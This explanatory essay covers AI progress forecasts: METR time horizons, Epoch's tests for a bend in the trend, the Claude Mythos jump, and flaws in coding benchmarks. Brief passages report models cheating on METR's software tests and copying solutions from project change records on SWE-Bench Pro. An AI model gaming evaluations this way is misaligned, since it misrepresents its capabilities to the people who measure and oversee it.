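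The computer scientist Cal Newport went furthest, asking in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* whether current AI might be "basically as good as it's going to be for a while". He argued that GPT-3 and GPT-4 were such large advances because OpenAI had pretrained bigger models on more text, but that this approach brought diminishing returns after GPT-4. From late 2024, he wrote, companies turned to post-training, which refines an existing model for particular kinds of task. He compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. He expected post-training to produce better products, but not the large leaps that chief executives were promising.

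Wildeford accepted most of the same history, including that pretraining had "kind of died down". But he compared AI to a rocket whose first stage had burned out while reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better tools kept it climbing. The disagreement was therefore about how much the newer methods could do, and the evidence from GPT-5 could not settle it. Wildeford said he did not know whether further reinforcement learning would keep producing gains, or whether those gains would spread to writing, research and analysis. He had noticed that GPT-5's writing got worse when it reasoned for longer.

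### Greenblatt's revision

Greenblatt published the most detailed revision. At the start of 2025, he thought there were fairly good arguments for very fast progress that year, especially in programming tasks that a computer can check. Companies were spending little on reinforcement learning compared with pretraining, so they had room to increase it quickly, and some of their larger pretraining runs might also start to work well. He thought that with such fast progress, METR's 50% horizon might have reached eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was nearly two doublings short of that.

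A reader asked whether he was overreacting to one model, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. He was also relying on other evidence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 had already come out somewhat below what the fast scenario required. Companies had by then greatly expanded reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, without producing a very large jump.

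Progress had still been quick. He estimated that METR's time horizon had doubled about every 210 days over the long run, every 185 days in 2024, and every 135 days so far in 2025, which made 2025 about 50% faster than the historical rate. He warned that the whole speed-up might have come from o3 and that growth since then might have been closer to the old pace. He expected a doubling about every 170 days for the next two years.

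Most of his revision comes from that rate and from the time still needed after the best models can do month-long tasks. Going from an 80% horizon of 25 minutes to a working month of about 167 hours takes between eight and nine doublings, or four years at 170 days each. To get there by the start of 2028, the horizon would have to double every 96 days on average, which he gave about a 25% chance. He thought automating research engineering would probably take substantially more than another year after that, and automating the rest of AI research perhaps 3 to 18 months more.

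| Full automation of AI research | Start of 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| By the start of 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| Between then and the start of 2033 | 25% | 30% |
| Later or never | 50% | 55% |

The first row comes directly from Greenblatt, and the others follow from his statement that the chance by 2033 had fallen from 50% to 45%. He lowered the probability for the years before 2029 by ten percentage points and raised it for the next four years by five.

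Greenblatt's probabilities for the later dates fell less because the same evidence also made it less likely that AI was about to level off shortly after GPT-4, as the time horizon kept growing on or above its trend. He saw a reasonable case for raising his probability for 2033, since he could now trust the trend more, but he decided that the failure of the fast scenario outweighed it.

Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo still disagreed after seeing the same data. Greenblatt gave a 10% or 15% chance that superexponential growth would make the horizon double, on average, twice as fast as he expected until models could reliably do month-long tasks. He reported Kokotajlo's figure as about 35%.

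### Why the same result can push people in opposite directions

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a single result can make one reasonable person expect slower progress and another expect faster progress. Ann and Ben disagree about how quickly the length of real jobs that models can do is growing. They consider three rates: fast (three doublings a year), steady (two) and stalled (none). Then a new model sets a modest record on a benchmark.

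Each possibility gives the result a likelihood, which is the chance of seeing such a record if that possibility is true. Ann and Ben agree on the likelihoods. A modest record would be surprising if progress were fast (0.1) and fairly normal if it were steady (0.5). It could also happen during a stall (0.3), since scores can creep up while real usefulness does not. Bayes' rule then gives the new probabilities:

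new probability = old probability × likelihood / total,

where the total is the sum of old probability × likelihood over all three possibilities.

| | Fast | Steady | Stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the result | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Ann before | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Ann after | 18% | 71% | 11% |
| Ben before | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Ben after | 3% | 56% | 42% |

For Ann, the three products are 0.05, 0.20 and 0.03, which sum to 0.28. Dividing each by 0.28 gives her new probabilities. She now expects 2.0 doublings in a year instead of 2.3, while Ben expects 1.2 instead of 1.1. Ann says progress is slower than she thought and Ben says it is faster, but the gap between their forecasts has shrunk by about a third.

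A possibility becomes more probable when the record's likelihood under it is higher than the total probability the observer assigned to the record. That total is 0.28 for Ann and 0.36 for Ben. The record's likelihood under a stall is 0.3, so it makes a stall slightly more probable for Ann and less probable for Ben. Ben's overall forecast rises only a little because he also gives up most of the small probability he had assigned to fast progress. If "fast" meant four doublings a year instead of three, his forecast would hardly change.

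If similar results keep arriving, each independent of the last, Ann's and Ben's estimates end up close together. After five results, Ann is 98% sure that progress is steady and Ben is 91% sure. Different starting points can therefore explain why people reacted differently to GPT-5 in August 2025, but not why they would still disagree after many more releases.

Disagreement lasts only if people assign different likelihoods to the same evidence. Suppose Ben believes that companies train their models on tasks much like those in the benchmark. He would then expect modest records even if models had stopped becoming more useful, so he raises the likelihood of a new record under a stall from 0.3 to 0.5, the same as under steady progress. The new record then raises his confidence in a stall from 50% to 54%. After five such records he is at 56%, and a hundred more would not change that, because the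 records are equally likely under the two possibilities he still takes seriously. Only a different kind of evidence could change his estimate, such as whether businesses get more done with each new model.

Newport reasoned much like this second version of Ben. He granted that the newer models scored much higher on particular benchmarks, but saw no matching leap in practical ability. He quoted Marcus, who did not hear many companies describe the models of 2025 as much more useful than those of 2024. Wildeford shared part of this worry. He noted that benchmarks favour tasks with clear answers, where reinforcement learning also helps most, so scores may exaggerate progress. Unlike Newport, he still treated the trend in those scores as a guide to the future. The EA Forum commenter was asking about returns on money, and a longer time horizon is only weak evidence on that unless the cost is also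 known.

### After the later releases

For about three months, the pessimistic readings seemed more plausible. Rob Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that GPT-5 was "bang on" the existing trend but "a massive flop" in the public imagination. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents slop and thought they would need another decade. OpenAI's next step also looked small. In November, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and called it on trend. A comparison with GPT-5 alone would have given a doubling time of about 14 months.

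Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 within days, and METR later estimated the model's time horizon at about five hours. In December, Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Opinion reversed just as Wiblin was finishing his research for a video on why experts had moved their forecasts later. He knew of no better explanation for the improvement than more data, computing power and reinforcement learning. Newport had expected only incremental gains from that kind of training.

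Newport's suggestion has held up worst. GPT-5 is now tied for 71st among the 242 models Epoch AI tracks. The top model leads it by 23 points on Epoch's index, more than GPT-5's 20-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Doubts about usefulness are harder to settle with scores, but Karpathy, who had judged agents by how they performed in his own work, also changed his mind.

Wildeford's description of GPT-5 as on trend has held up. He and Greenblatt were also right that the very fast scenario had not arrived in 2025, though it was only about half a year late. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, which it corrected to about 12 in March. Both figures exceed the eight hours that Greenblatt had associated with August 2025. Part of the rise since GPT-5 comes from a change in measurement. Epoch AI now lists GPT-5 itself at 3 hours 23 minutes, probably because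 METR has moved to a larger set of tasks. Starting from that figure, a doubling every 170 days would have given about 9 hours in early April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos exceeded 16 hours, the most that METR's tasks can reliably measure.

People betting on the question were also too cautious. In October 2025, traders in Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025) gave about a 22% chance that any model released by the end of August 2026 would reach a time horizon of 16 hours. They gave a 35% chance that the longest would be under eight hours, which would have meant a doubling time of seven months or longer.

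By the spring of 2026 Greenblatt had reversed his revision. Writing for Redwood Research, he reported that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2's coding version had both significantly exceeded his expectations. He didn't consider that much of a reason to change his forecast, since some models will always beat the trend, but then Opus 4.6 exceeded his expectations too. He also expected companies to use much more computing power for training that year. He now put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at perhaps 26%, almost where he had started in January 2025.

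The argument about diminishing returns has held up better than Newport's because later models don't directly contradict it. Benchmark scores have risen a great deal since GPT-5, but companies have also spent far more, and the scores don't show how much each further gain cost to develop.

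## Whether the trend has bent, and how the choice of data decides it

The most aggressive forecasts assume that doubling times will shrink. If they have started to, the trend across past models should show a bend. But the record is short, its newest points are the least certain, and analysts who make different but reasonable choices about which models, tasks and dates to include reach different answers.

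### Eight curves on four measures

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested four measures for a bend. One was its own index, the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5. Another was METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale. Epoch built the other two using much the same statistical method as for the ECI. One combines results from several mathematics benchmarks, and the other is based on WeirdML V2, the test of unusual machine-learning problems.

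Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. Here y is the score, t is time, and the other letters are numbers chosen to fit the data.

| Curve | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | two separate lines | One pace for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Line with a break | one line, or one that changes slope | Software decides whether and where to put the break |
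| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gentle acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Pace rises by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration set by p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Pace multiplies by a fixed factor each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Score becomes infinite at time t₀ |

A flexible curve can match past scores closely by fitting their random variation, so Epoch judged each curve on scores that had not been used to fit it. For the ECI, it fitted the curves to data up to June 2024 and measured their errors on later scores. It then added one more observation, refitted the curves, and repeated the process until the end of the data. It had decided beforehand to rank the curves by their errors over the six months after each cutoff, a compromise between testing a real forecast and working with little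 data.

Epoch also prepared the data in four ways. One version kept only models that beat every earlier score, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two had a value for every day, with one holding each record flat until the next and the other drawing a straight line between records. The main conclusions were the same in all four. To test each ranking, Epoch checked whether dropping one model, or any tenth of the daily values, would change which curve ranked first.

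On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separating reasoning models from other models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started at a higher level than the earlier trend predicted, then improved two to three times as fast as other models had. Epoch therefore concludes that there was both a jump and a faster pace.

This is good evidence that progress on these measures has been faster since late 2024 than before, but much weaker evidence about future progress. Several other bending curves did nearly as well, and Epoch could not determine a growth rate. Two straight lines imply a faster but constant pace, while a hyperbola implies infinite capability on a particular date. A six-month test can hardly distinguish such curves. The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight, since nobody could have drawn the second line in June 2024, three months before o1-preview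 came out.

The three measures also overlap. Todd's best guess was that advanced mathematics accounts for much of the recent change in top models' ECI scores, so the ECI and the mathematics index partly measure the same gains.

### A programming test without a bend

A single straight line predicted best on WeirdML V2. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts scores on the benchmark into hours of human work and also finds that one curve fits well from June 2023 to February 2026. Language models estimated the human times in that analysis, and there are no measured times to check them against.

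Epoch's possible explanation is that WeirdML V2 gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies have not concentrated their recent reinforcement learning on working under such restrictions. Epoch also warned that it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes any change of pace hard to detect.

Epoch limits its finding to programming and mathematics, where the three accelerating measures are concentrated. Companies have deliberately worked on both, and a program can check the answers, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up at all, and the four measures cannot be used to tell whether it has.

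A program can also score answers on WeirdML, yet Epoch found no acceleration there. If Epoch's explanation is right, progress accelerates only on tasks that a program can check and that companies train models to do under similar conditions.

### METR changes its tasks

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) changed the set of tasks used to measure the time horizon. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR then retested 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out models that were no longer available, needed major changes to the test software, or had been far from the frontier when released.

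The new tasks made recent progress look faster, but the starting date of the trend made a bigger difference.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first row hardly tests the new tasks, because METR had to reuse its old estimates for every model from before 2023. If the horizon had doubled at a constant rate, the starting date would make little difference, but in both columns later starts give shorter doubling times. This agrees with Epoch's finding of a bend, although the last row relies on the fewest models.

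The new tasks changed the estimates for the same models. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones makes the trend line steeper. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty and so reflected a slightly different trend, but it considered them an improvement overall.

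The mix of difficulty also matters because Drew Nguyen and Fithian found that, between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI. On the new tasks, GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. Part of the steep rise in those months may come from crossing that range.

That can't account for all of it, because growth stayed fast at longer horizons. METR estimated o3's time horizon at two hours and later estimated Claude Opus 4.6's at about 12. The two models came out 295 days apart, so the time horizon doubled roughly every 115 days.

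METR nevertheless prefers a single exponential trend. When it introduced the measure in March 2025, an exponential fitted the models released since 2019 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve, because it has seen no sign of growth slowing and the early part of such a curve looks exponential anyway. The March 2025 comparison predates most reasoning models, so it doesn't contradict Epoch's result.

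People who accept that the trend bent still disagree about whether the faster pace will last. One side thinks the speedup was a one-time step. At first, companies spent so little on reinforcement learning that they could increase it many times over with little effect on their budgets. Once it takes a large share of their computing power, it can grow only about as fast as the total, and the doubling time should return to about seven months. The other side expects further advances of the same kind, or help from AI itself, to keep the pace up. The models of 2026 are the first real test, but the pace is hard to measure over a few months.

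### Two models, 109 days apart

METR originally estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 137 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's at 289 minutes. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November, 109 days later. The horizon therefore doubled log₂(289/137), or 1.08, times in 109 days. That gives a doubling time of 101 days, about half the long-run figure.

However, METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. (Its table from the following January has nearly the same interval, 1 hour 50 minutes to 21 hours 8 minutes.) The next table repeats the calculation with the ends of METR's original interval, and then with its estimates for both models on the new tasks.

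| GPT-5 | Opus 4.5 | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 h 17 min | 4 h 49 min (estimate) | 1.08 | 101 days |
| 2 h 17 min | 1 h 49 min (lower end) | −0.33 | none, the horizon shrank |
| 2 h 17 min | 20 h 25 min (upper end) | 3.16 | 34 days |
| 3 h 34 min (new tasks) | 5 h 20 min (new tasks) | 0.58 | 188 days |

The second and third rows overstate the uncertainty because both models attempted the same tasks. An unusually easy or hard set of tasks would shift both horizons in the same direction, so the errors would partly cancel out. The last row is more troubling because the doubling time went from about half the long-run figure to almost exactly that figure, even though the models and dates are the same and METR's revised estimates are well inside its old margins of error.

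Comparing models released further apart gives a much firmer answer. On the new tasks, the first version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes 986 days later. That is one doubling every 151 days. Using the low or high end of Opus 4.5's new interval changes the result only to 176 or 128 days. But an average over almost three years can hide a change in the last six months. Detecting a recent bend requires a short window, in which revising a single estimate can make the bend appear or disappear.

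### The top of the scale

On 20 February 2026, METR published an estimated time horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described the reaction as going "from feverish to panicked". Some people took the result as a sign of superexponential growth.

At the higher standard of 80% success, Todd judged Opus 4.6 to be on trend or slightly below it, with a horizon of about an hour. Its 50% horizon was about 14 times as long as its 80% horizon, whereas METR had found it to be four to six times as long in earlier models. Opus 4.6 may have been unusually good at long tasks for a model that still failed a fair number of short ones, or METR may have had too few long tasks to measure the 50% horizon accurately.

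An invented example shows how easily that can happen. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of two-hour tasks. In METR's formula, β sets how quickly success falls with each doubling of task length. If β is 0.6, the model's success rate falls to 50% on tasks of about 25 hours. If β is 0.7, it falls to 50% at about 18 hours. The two values give nearly the same success rate on one-hour tasks, 94% and 95%, and differ by four percentage points on eight-hour tasks, 73% and 69%. METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, far too few to detect a difference that small.

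METR's own mistake in applying regularisation, a technique that stops fitted values from becoming extreme, had a similar effect. Alexander Barry of METR (2026) explained in March that fixing it shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 14.5 hours to about 12. Barry warned that the results were becoming more sensitive to such choices as models mastered the tasks. Barry also found that giving every model the same β predicted unseen results better, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed the improvement on 11 of their 12 measures of accuracy.

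In a progress report for February, METR (2026) called the expanded collection "now nearly saturated". According to The Decoder, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR said this was "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks". As of August, it had not published horizons for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. It gives limited staff time as a general reason for such gaps.

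The Mythos figure allows a rough check of the one-time step. If the horizon had gone back to doubling every 196 days after the release of Opus 4.5, it would have reached about 8.6 hours by 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos. That is just above the bottom of METR's interval for Mythos and about half of its central figure. The faster pace therefore probably continued into the spring of 2026, but this evidence comes from one model, in the range where METR's test is least reliable.

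Cotra guessed in March that agents would have a horizon of more than 100 hours on METR's kind of task by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. She doubted that her colleagues could create suitable tasks quickly enough. The labor required is one obstacle. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so timing one 40-hour task takes 160 hours of skilled work, roughly a month of one person's time. Some of those people will fail, and METR averages only the successful times.

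Errors in the human completion times could also hide a bend. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger people may have done the harder tasks. If so, METR's recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for easy ones, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. Outsiders can't check this without more data from METR.

METR's update of 20 November, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. It shows some abilities still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America, so METR can track checkable work beyond the old limit. But the lengths of the added tasks are estimates, and METR's staff have to judge some of the open-ended work themselves. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who doubted in 2024 how far longer reasoning could take AI, welcomed the more creative tests and said much more work was needed.

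### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

While METR was running out of tasks, Anthropic reported a bend in the trend on its own index, the AECI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* explains that the size of the bend depended on where Anthropic divided the earlier models from the later ones.

| Break placed at | Points per year before | Points per year after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 times |
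| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 times |

A later break leaves fewer models from which to estimate the slope after it. With the break at Opus 4.6, that slope depends almost entirely on the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced 61 days after releasing Opus 4.6.

The same chart also supports two estimates of how many months of progress the jump was worth. Read by eye, the scores rise from about 153 to about 161. Those 8 points would have taken six months at the old pace, which matches Todd's figure. The steeper fitted slope implies a rise of about 11 points in the same 61 days, which gives the essay's figure of 8.6 months. The essay acknowledges that the readings by eye may be off. Todd also noted that if Mythos counted as released a month after its announcement, it would represent six months of progress in three, a doubling of the pace instead of a tripling.

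These differences grow when analysts convert the jump into hours of work. The essay started from 8.6 months of progress and assumed that horizons double every three months, to get a horizon of 87 hours for Mythos. With six months of progress, the same method gives 48 hours. Todd's estimate was about 40 hours. The upper end of METR's interval was 55 hours, but its tasks were too short to test the higher estimates fairly.

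Epoch had not yet scored Mythos on its public scale, but Todd cited an outside estimate of about 161, roughly on the faster trend that Epoch dates from early 2024. He at first treated this as a conflict between two indices with different benchmarks, until a reader corrected him. The estimate came from Ramez Naam, who had converted Anthropic's own scores to Epoch's scale to compare Mythos with models from OpenAI and Google. Both charts therefore used the same scores for Mythos. It was far ahead of the trend for Anthropic's models but about level with the industry trend, as one would expect if Anthropic had been behind on this scale and caught up.

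The conversion may contain errors. According to the essay, Naam's chart gives Claude 3 Opus a score that doesn't match the public one. Todd had also heard that Anthropic set its scale incorrectly. Epoch gives the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points, but Anthropic allegedly gave that score to a newer version of the model, and Naam's conversion did not fully correct for this.

If Anthropic kept GPT-5 at 150, as Epoch does, the mistake would stretch the scale. If the newer Sonnet's correct score were 133, for example, the 17 points between it and GPT-5 would become 20, and a model shown at 161 should be at about 159. Correcting this would bring Mythos closer to the industry's trend. It would not change the speed-up among Anthropic's own models, because stretching a scale multiplies the slopes before and after the break by the same factor.

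### What could have caused it

Todd considered four explanations: chance, an unusual increase in computing power, general skills that help with every long task, and faster research thanks to AI. He found the first two most plausible.

One model is weak evidence of a new trend. Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which landed on the line its models had followed before Mythos. That counts against a general change of pace at the company. But nine days was too short for Mythos to have contributed much to Opus 4.7, so the result doesn't rule out a later acceleration.

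The evidence for computing power comes from Mythos's price and estimated size. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's earlier models, from which Todd inferred that it was about five times as large. The essay also quotes Greenblatt's speculation that Anthropic trained it with around 10²⁷ operations. That roughly matches Epoch's long-run trend for the largest training runs, so the run may have been exceptional only by Anthropic's standards, which fits the idea that the company was catching up. Anthropic couldn't keep repeating the jump at the same rate, since a fivefold increase every two months would make its models more than 15,000 times as large within a year.

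General agent skills would be a more lasting cause. If Mythos had become better at planning and correcting its mistakes, it should have gained most on long jobs, and there is some evidence that it did. Early testers said that, for the first time, they could leave a model alone on tasks lasting many hours. In Anthropic's tests, it completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's, which would make this kind of gain look larger on Anthropic's index. But three tasks are very few, and a bigger model could have gained on long jobs for other reasons.

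The explanation with the most serious consequences is that AI is speeding up research, but in April it had the weakest support. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the gains and concluded that those it could identify came from human research without significant help from AI. It said it could not prove this publicly because the details were sensitive. Todd also thought AI's effect was small, probably making overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. At that rate, two months would produce 2.4 months' worth of progress, far short of six.

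If the cause was a lucky result or a single large training run, later models' scores should continue from a higher level but rise at the old rate. Scores should keep rising faster than before if the cause was general skills or faster research. In November, METR used a chart that included unreleased models to estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, and it rejected the idea that this was only a one-time jump.

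dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew that chart with different selections, such as public models only, Opus models only, or the largest type of model available at each time. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matched the data quite well. In that version, part of what looks like a doubled pace is a one-time gain from a bigger model, and the lasting acceleration is smaller. It is hard for outsiders to decide between the two versions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

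## Whether higher scores mean more useful models

The arguments over METR's and Epoch's trend lines rest on the assumption that a model with a higher score is more useful. Dean Valentine gave an early reason to doubt this when he reported that newer models had brought little or no improvement at his security company. Scores can also understate improvement, because once the best models have nearly mastered a test, even a much better model can score only slightly higher.

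Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI suggested that rising scores had not brought matching economic effects because researchers had mostly not been trying to measure usefulness. In 2016, language models seemed so weak that the people working on them rarely thought of them as doing economically useful tasks. So they built benchmarks as cheap, simple stand-ins for real work, and then AI improved faster than they had expected. If that is right, the gap between scores and effects could have arisen without anyone cheating, and tests built from paid work should narrow it.

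### How a score can rise without the model becoming more useful

The sceptics of 2025 pointed out that a score can rise because test questions leaked into the training data or because developers tuned the model to a well-known benchmark. Some models also cheat during the test. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often in METR's software tests than any other publicly released model METR had run on them.

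Even a legitimate score can overstate how useful a model is, because benchmark tasks are tidier than most jobs. The question contains everything the model needs, and a program can grade the answer. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes one of its researchers trying AI on messier work. Claude Code built a functioning copy of an interactive website for an economic model, but the copy had too many factual errors and missing parts to be usable. An article by Claude Opus 4.5 looked acceptable at first, but the researcher would rather have rewritten it from scratch. The researcher estimated an even chance that AI could write a publishable article by around the end of 2028, given two rounds of comments from colleagues.

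The other common problem is reliability. Suppose a job takes a person five hours, and checking a model's attempt takes one. If the attempt fails, the person does the job by hand. With a success rate of p, the expected time is 1 + 5 × (1 − p) hours. At 20% that comes to five hours, so the model saves no time. A model whose score triples from 5% to 15% therefore still takes more time to check than it saves. Going from 20% to 90% cuts the expected time from five hours to an hour and a half.

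The last few points on a benchmark can then matter a great deal. If an unnoticed mistake takes 50 hours to fix, checking is worthwhile until the model fails less than 2% of the time. When the model succeeds 95% of the time, the job takes an expected hour and a quarter with checking. At 99%, the person can stop checking, and the expected time falls to half an hour. The four-point rise cuts the expected time by more than half.

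### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows how a single benchmark can make models look both better and worse than they are. It consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the fix, and it solves the problem if its own fix passes tests it hasn't seen. By February 2026 progress seemed to have slowed, because the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

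OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required details that the problem description didn't mention. One required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that used another name failed. Other tests covered bugs that the description left out.

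That makes 82 flawed problems. If no honest repair could pass them, the highest possible score was about 84%, and a model at 80.9% could gain only about three more points. The test therefore caused at least part of the apparent slowdown.

Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which added about six percentage points to its score. In one case the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`. The description didn't call for it, but the model's written reasoning referred to when the software's makers had added it. OpenAI then tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for signs of leaks, and all three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Leaks and overly narrow tests make each other worse, because a test that accepts only the original programmer's choices favors a model that remembers those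 choices over one that is only good at programming.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July it withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. A LessWrong user who audited the whole set estimated in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* that 15–24% are unsolvable. If every task that OpenAI considers broken were impossible, no model could have scored much above 70% without cheating. The best score is higher than that, so some of the broken tasks must be too easy to pass, and OpenAI found tests so thin that an incomplete repair could pass. Some models also copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, which led the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis to drop SWE-Bench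 Pro before OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

A newer version, SWE-Bench Pro V2, is already nearly saturated. In October 2026, three models had scores above 99% on the leaderboard at Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI.

### Changes that pass the tests but that nobody would accept

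In an open-source project, a maintainer reads each proposed change, even one that passes the tests, and decides whether to merge it, meaning to make it part of the project. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a change.

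The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore treats a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%. Even after this correction, about half of the AI changes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. On average, the models' scores were 24 percentage points lower than the automated grader's.

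The maintainers rejected some changes only for their style, and others because they broke something else or did not fix the bug. The merge rate hardly improved between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many attempts that would once have failed the tests now passed them and were rejected only because the code was untidy.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of mergeable work. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas people usually revise their changes after a review. Better instructions might also have solved many of the problems. The result is still better evidence than an earlier METR comparison, which covered 18 tasks and one model and used METR's own staff as reviewers.

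Forecasters need to know whether the gap is growing. If the jobs a model can do in practice are always a fifth as long as its time horizon suggests, and time horizons double every four months, practical ability trails the chart by about nine months but grows just as fast. If the gap keeps widening, the chart also overstates the pace of progress. METR found that the merge rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automated score, but this is weak evidence that the gap is widening. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counts only models that were the best of their time. In one of the three projects, the merge rate rose faster than the automated score. Naam's finding that task lengths inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than METR's chart predicted is a stronger reason to doubt the chart's pace.

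Cognition, a company that sells coding agents, has since built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers helped write the original 150 tasks, each of which took about 40 hours of work. A solution passes if it has no faults that a maintainer would refuse to accept. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the grading combines hidden tests with a maintainer's checklist, which covers whether the change breaks anything else and whether it follows the project's conventions.

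Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October 2026. In the comparison Anthropic published in November, Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 49.1%. That figure may not be the share of changes a maintainer would merge, since the original FrontierCode reported a graded score as well as a pass rate. Fable 5.2's score is far below the 99% that Claude Fable 5.1 reached on SWE-Bench Pro V2. Some of the difference comes from stricter grading and some from harder problems, but the two scores alone aren't enough to work out how much each contributes.

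### Getting easy questions right every time

Most benchmarks report how often a model is right on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models get easy questions right every time. In one question, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers, who work at Google, had 18 models answer every question six times. They used those answers to estimate how often a model would get all four versions right on four tries each, or 16 out of 16.

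The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. If mistakes were random, a model with their average accuracy would get all 16 right only about 60% of the time. The actual figure is higher because mistakes cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on one try and 97.5% when it had to answer the same question correctly four times, so it nearly always fails the same questions. Users can learn to avoid repeatable mistakes like these, unlike random ones.

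About 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misreading a direction. Longer reasoning helps much less with these. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

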